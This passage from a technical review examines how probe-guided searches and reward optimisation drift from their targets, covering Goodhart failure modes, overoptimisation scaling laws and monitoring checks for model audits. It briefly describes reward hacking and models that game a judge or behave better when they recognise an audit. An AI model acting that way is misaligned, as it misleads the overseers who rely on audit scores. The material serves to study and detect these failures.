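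An excess that is the same in every beam search cancels out when we subtract one result from another. But the probes learned from a judge's scores, so they may have learned some of its mistakes. The paper doesn't name the model that scored the training audits. If it was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also gave the final scores for Gemma 3, the probes could have led the search towards replies that Sonnet overrates, which would make part of their 0.06 to 0.10 lead illusory. On Gemma 4 31B, the probes' lead was just as large when Opus gave the final scores, which is reassuring, although two Claude models may well make similar mistakes. People could check this by reading the highest-scoring reply from each audit, which would be 180 replies for each kind of search on each model.

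## How does a search drift from the behaviour it was meant to find, and how is drift caught?

In every search described so far, the target model stays frozen, so a given prompt always produces the same hidden states and the same range of answers. Drift can arise only because the search changes the prompts. Training a model against a probe on its own hidden states is riskier, because the hidden states can change as well. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) found that choosing the best of 16 answers with a probe raised accuracy by 12.1 points, while training the model to maximise the same probe's score lowered accuracy by 25 points. This is weak evidence, because the paper is a Stanford course report on a student project that used a 0.5-billion-parameter model.

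### Four ways for a score to fail

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguished four mechanisms behind this: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Any of them could affect a probe. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines all four.

Regressional failure comes from ordinary error. If a score is the true value plus noise, the highest-scoring candidate is usually one whose noise was favourable. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, calculate the size of the effect. If the true value X and the noise Z are independent and normal with mean 0, a candidate with score s has an expected true value of

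s · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)).

With equal variances, half of the apparent advantage is noise. A length probe fitted by least squares largely corrects for this, because it pulls uncertain predictions towards the average, but only for prompts like those it was fitted to. The inflated top scores in audits, described earlier, have the same cause. Regressional failure alone never makes the true value fall as the score rises, so if measured lengths go down while predicted lengths go up, something else is wrong.

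Extremal failure happens when a search leaves the range in which the score and the behaviour were related. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares it to extrapolating instead of interpolating, and describes it as harder to anticipate than regressional failure. The length probe is an obvious candidate for this kind of failure, since no label exceeded 16,384 tokens and the probe's predictions late in the searches were apparently many times higher than that.

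In causal failure, the score depends on something that accompanies the behaviour without producing it. If hard puzzles tend to list many conditions, a probe could learn to respond to the number of conditions, and a search could then add conditions that make the puzzle no harder. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case from ordinary model training. A reward model had learned to give high scores to responses that contained apologies, and the model being trained exploited this until training collapsed.

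In adversarial failure, an agent games the score. A capable auditor model might work out what the judge rewards and write conversations that score highly without exposing a real failure. A target that recognised an audit might behave better than usual, which would make low scores misleading. Gao and colleagues didn't expect adversarial failure in their experiments because their GPT-3-family models were too weak for it, but that reason no longer applies to the models that now run audits.

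### True reward rises, then falls

Gao and colleagues measured drift in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train a language model to score highly on it. Human labels are expensive, so the researchers replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on most of these. They then maximised a small model's score and recorded how the gold model scored the resulting answers.

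They measured how far each search had moved by its KL divergence,

KL = Σ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the probability of output x before the search and P(x) is its probability afterwards. Choosing the best of n outputs gives a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward followed these curves:

- best of n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

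The constants α and β depend on the small reward model and on the search method. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

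The table shows a best-of-n curve with invented constants, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| Candidates | KL divergence | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 10 million | 15.1 | 3.89 | 0.86 |

Choosing from ten million candidates is no better here than choosing from eight. The earlier formula for the best of n can't produce this fall, because it assumes that the score and the behaviour are related in the same way among the highest-scoring candidates as among the rest.

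Reinforcement learning can drift much further than best-of-n selection, because its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while that of best-of-n grows only with the logarithm of n. The two aren't directly comparable, since reinforcement learning needs more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement. Repeated mild selection also adds up. Keeping four of eight branches, as Jao and Lampinen's audits do, can at most double the probability of any continuation. Each turn therefore adds at most log 2 = 0.69 to the KL divergence, and twelve turns add at most 8.3, about as much as choosing the best of 11,000.

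With larger reward models or more labels, gold reward fell later and by less. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Gao and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, which lowers the reward in proportion to the KL divergence from the search's starting point, to keep the search close to it. The penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings.

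They attribute the β term, which causes the fall, mostly to extremal failure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves in methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, and fitted the reinforcement learning curve to them. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the problem and may have made it worse.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that, in a simplified model, no method can gain more than

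σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward, K is the limit on KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more labels can raise the limit, and they raise it slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 37%.

In their experiments, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels. For the smallest reward models trained on those labels, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true reward reached, and a curve in log M explained 99.0%. The data therefore don't establish the square root, but they show that the benefit of extra labels shrinks quickly. The proof also assumes that a comparison reveals nothing about answers outside it. Its exact limit doesn't apply to probes, which are useful only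 because they generalise to new prompts. The rule of thumb may still hold, in which case the number of candidates worth scoring should grow at most in proportion to the number of labels, because the KL divergence of best-of-n selection is roughly log n − 1.

### Rare, enormous errors

Liu and colleagues include a KL penalty in their search. Whether it prevents drift depends on how common very large errors are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if, for every t above 0, e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, which means extreme values become rarer only slowly as they get larger.

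Suppose one prompt in a million has a quirk that adds 10,000 to its score and changes nothing else. If the search raises the frequency of such prompts to one in a thousand, the average score goes up by about 10. The KL divergence is only 0.006, because the other prompts keep almost the same probabilities. If the errors instead had an exponential tail, which isn't heavy, an error of 10,000 would have a probability of about e^−10,000. Raising that to one in a thousand would take a KL divergence of about 10, so a KL penalty would discourage it.

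Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is not, some policies (ways of choosing outputs) have arbitrarily high scores, almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true value. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. They do not prove that training will find such policies, and they think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both grow.

They also prove that if the error and the true value are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. Answer length doesn't meet these conditions, because providers cap it and the probe's errors probably depend on the kind of puzzle. Once most answers reach the cap, a search can raise its score only by exploiting the probe's errors.

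*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion without a KL penalty. Normally distributed error only weakens the relation between score and goal. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, score and goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores, so choosing a higher-scoring candidate gives a worse result.

Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two open reward models to see what real errors look like. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, including those for 16,000 texts written by a language model. They also searched directly for high-scoring strings of tokens. Using the best of these 1% of the time would have required a KL divergence of over 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. This suggests that the errors were light-tailed too, though the evidence covers only those two models. Nobody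 has published such a test for a length probe, although scoring thousands of prompts would take only one pass per prompt.

A searcher can prevent catastrophic Goodhart by capping the score. For a length probe, a natural cap is the longest length in its training labels, because the probe was not trained on anything longer. Candidates that reach the cap all get the same score, so someone has to measure their actual lengths to rank them.

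*Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that over-optimisation comes mainly from errors among high-reward outputs, and that ranking those outputs correctly is enough to guide training. A low average error on ordinary prompts is therefore weak evidence that a search won't drift.

### Correlated before the search, not after

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy by its correlation with the true reward over the situations visited by a base policy, which is the behaviour before optimisation. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. The definition does not limit how far the two rewards can differ in situations that the base policy never visits.

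One of their examples is a simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true goal is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with short commutes when people drive normally. A policy trained on speed blocked the motorway's entrance ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved fast, but the cars on the ramps never arrived. The table shows true reward in all five of their test settings. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

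| Setting | Base policy | Proxy maximised freely | Best result with a χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model trained on feedback | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes (toy example) | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The χ² divergence also measures distance from the base policy, but it penalises rare situations more heavily than KL divergence does. The last column shows the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, so a searcher would need direct measurements to find that strength.

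Their theorem gives the smallest true gain that a given correlation r guarantees. With both rewards rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy,

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r.

For best-of-n selection, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1. The next table applies the theorem to the length probe, whose correlation is 0.556, assuming its scores are normally distributed. The middle column uses the earlier formula, which also assumes that score and behaviour are jointly normal.

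| Candidates | Expected gain if jointly normal | Gain guaranteed by the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 0.79 | −0.14 |
| 16 | 0.98 | −0.85 |

For a group of eight, the correlation alone doesn't guarantee any improvement. The theorem's guarantee covers the worst possible pattern of errors, so the real gain is probably closer to the middle column, but a correlation alone can't rule that worst pattern out. Reinforcement learning can raise χ² far above any value in the table, and then the theorem guarantees nothing useful.

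*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two levels of accuracy, the more accurate reward model can make a search improve much more slowly. This happens when the more accurate model gives nearly the same score to everything the initial policy produces, so the search has little signal to improve on.

### Eight copies of one prompt

Liu and colleagues' searches went wrong more visibly. They ran searches with and without the diversity reward and measured how similar the prompts in each group were. Without the reward, similarity averaged 0.99 across the three limits on prompt length. At two of the limits it was 1.0000, so the generator was writing essentially the same prompt eight times. With the reward, the average was 0.54. With a weaker version of the reward, one of the three searches still collapsed completely into repetition.

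This result shows that the search had narrowed, but not that the reward was inaccurate. Even with perfect measurements of length, a search would tend to settle on the prompt with the longest answer, because a reward for length alone doesn't favour variety. Likewise, varied prompts wouldn't show that the reward was accurate, since eight very different prompts could all exploit errors in the probe.

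Running the repeated prompt a few times on the source model would have shown whether it really produced long reasoning. Liu and colleagues don't report doing this for the collapsed searches.

Collapse makes drift more harmful and harder to detect. If the search has collapsed to one prompt and the probe is wrong about it, the whole search has failed. Rankings within a group also become meaningless when its members are almost identical. The search algorithm divides each group's scores by their standard deviation, so it can turn tiny differences between near-copies into a strong training signal.

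### Checks for each kind of failure

The most direct check for extremal failure is to measure some of the current candidates at regular intervals and see whether the gap between the average prediction and the average measurement grows. Held-out data from before the search can't reveal this gap.

The average prediction can look right even when the ranking is useless, so the searcher should also calculate the rank correlation between predicted and measured values within groups of current candidates. A low correlation can be a sign of causal failure, in which the candidates differ in a feature that raises the score but doesn't affect the behaviour. The searcher can confirm this by changing only that feature and measuring again. If adding conditions to a puzzle raises the predicted length but not the measured length, the probe is relying on a feature that doesn't affect length.

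The usual repair is to refit the probe on prompts from the search itself. Because the target is frozen, the old labels remain correct, and the searcher can add the new ones to them. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their curve. If a search covers a total distance d in k equal stages and refits after each, every stage contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

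Refitting over k stages therefore adds βd log k, so going from one stage to four adds as much as going from four to sixteen. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same after every refit and that the distances add up, which the researchers hadn't tested. Refitting also doesn't reduce regressional failure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the definition from Laidlaw and colleagues and proves, under its own assumptions, that maximising its repaired reward gives a true reward at least as high as the base policy's.

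Between measurements, a searcher can use an ensemble, a set of probes fitted separately to the same task. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) recommends this kind of uncertainty estimate as a practical remedy for over-optimisation. In the invented example below, five probes predict the logarithm of length for two prompts, and each prompt's final score is the mean of the five predictions minus their standard deviation.

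| Prompt | Five predictions | Mean | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9.2, 9.3, 9.1, 9.2, 9.2 | 9.20 | 0.06 | 9.14 |
| B | 8.6, 10.9, 9.0, 10.6, 8.9 | 9.60 | 0.95 | 8.65 |

B has the higher average, but the probes disagree about it, so the search chooses A. The extra probes take almost no compute because they all read the same hidden state. However, five probes fitted to labels that stop at 16,384 tokens may all be wrong in the same direction beyond that limit, and a penalty for disagreement wouldn't catch the error. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues whose title says that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Probes that read different layers or learn from different labels should be less likely to make the same mistake.

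The searcher can catch regressional failure just by running the winning prompts again and reporting the new results instead of the ones that got them selected. Adversarial failure is harder to catch, and the best protection is probably a judge, or a person, whose scores have never influenced the search.

### A schedule with numbers

Suppose a developer audits its own model for sycophancy. A generator writes user messages in groups of eight, and a probe predicts the score, from 0 to 1, that a judge would give the model's reply to each message. The developer fitted the probe to 1,000 judged replies. After every 30 groups, the current generator writes five extra groups, and the judge scores all 40 replies.

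If judge scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 40 scores has a 95% margin of about 0.06, and the difference between two such averages has a margin of about 0.09. These margins are calculated as if the replies were independent, so the real ones may be somewhat wider.

| Groups so far | Average predicted score | Average judge score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
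| 30 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| 90 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.25 |

At 60 groups, the gap is no larger than the margin and the judge's scores are still rising, so the search continues. Over the next 30 groups, the predictions rise by 0.18 but the judge's scores don't rise, so the developer pauses the search.

The developer next checks whether the probe can still rank candidates. Five groups are too few to tell, because a probe that guessed at random could easily order anywhere from 37% to 63% of the pairs within groups correctly. The developer therefore has the judge score another 20 groups. With 25 groups in total, that range narrows to between 44% and 56%. The probe orders 53% of the pairs correctly, which is within the range, so there is no good evidence that it still ranks candidates better than chance.

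The developer adds those 200 scored replies to the training data, refits the probe on all 1,200 labels, restores the generator to its state at 60 groups, and runs it for another 30 groups. The next check uses newly written messages, so it is also a fair test of the refitted probe. The average judge score is 0.65. After 30 more groups it is 0.66, a change well within the margin, and the developer stops. One check without improvement could be bad luck, so a more cautious rule would wait for two.

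The search has scored 150 groups, or 1,200 candidates. Six checks used 240 judge scores and the diagnosis used 160. With the original 1,000 labels, the total is 1,400, more than the 1,200 scores needed to judge every candidate directly, so the probe saves nothing in a search of this size. If three such searches used the same original labels, they would need 2,200 scores in total instead of 3,600. The saving becomes large only when the search scores many thousands of candidates between checks, which is also when it can drift furthest.

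### The judge is a surrogate too

The developer wants to know whether the model flatters people, and the judge's score, which the schedule uses as ground truth, is only a proxy for that. A search can therefore drift away from real sycophancy even while the probe's predictions match the judge's scores perfectly, and none of the checks against the judge would reveal the drift.

Gao and colleagues describe the same limitation in their experiments, where the gold reward model could differ from what people want. Human labels can also mislead, and Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. In their language model experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues left out the comparison with training on the "true" reward because that reward was itself a model and a strong enough search could exploit it.

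Length is an easier target in this respect, because counting tokens involves no judgement. For sycophancy, the developer needs people to rate some of the highest-scoring replies at each check without seeing the judge's scores, and then needs to compare the two sets of ratings. If the judge's average keeps rising while the readers' ratings stay flat, the developer needs to replace the judge or change its instructions, because refitting the probe to the judge's scores would only reproduce the error.
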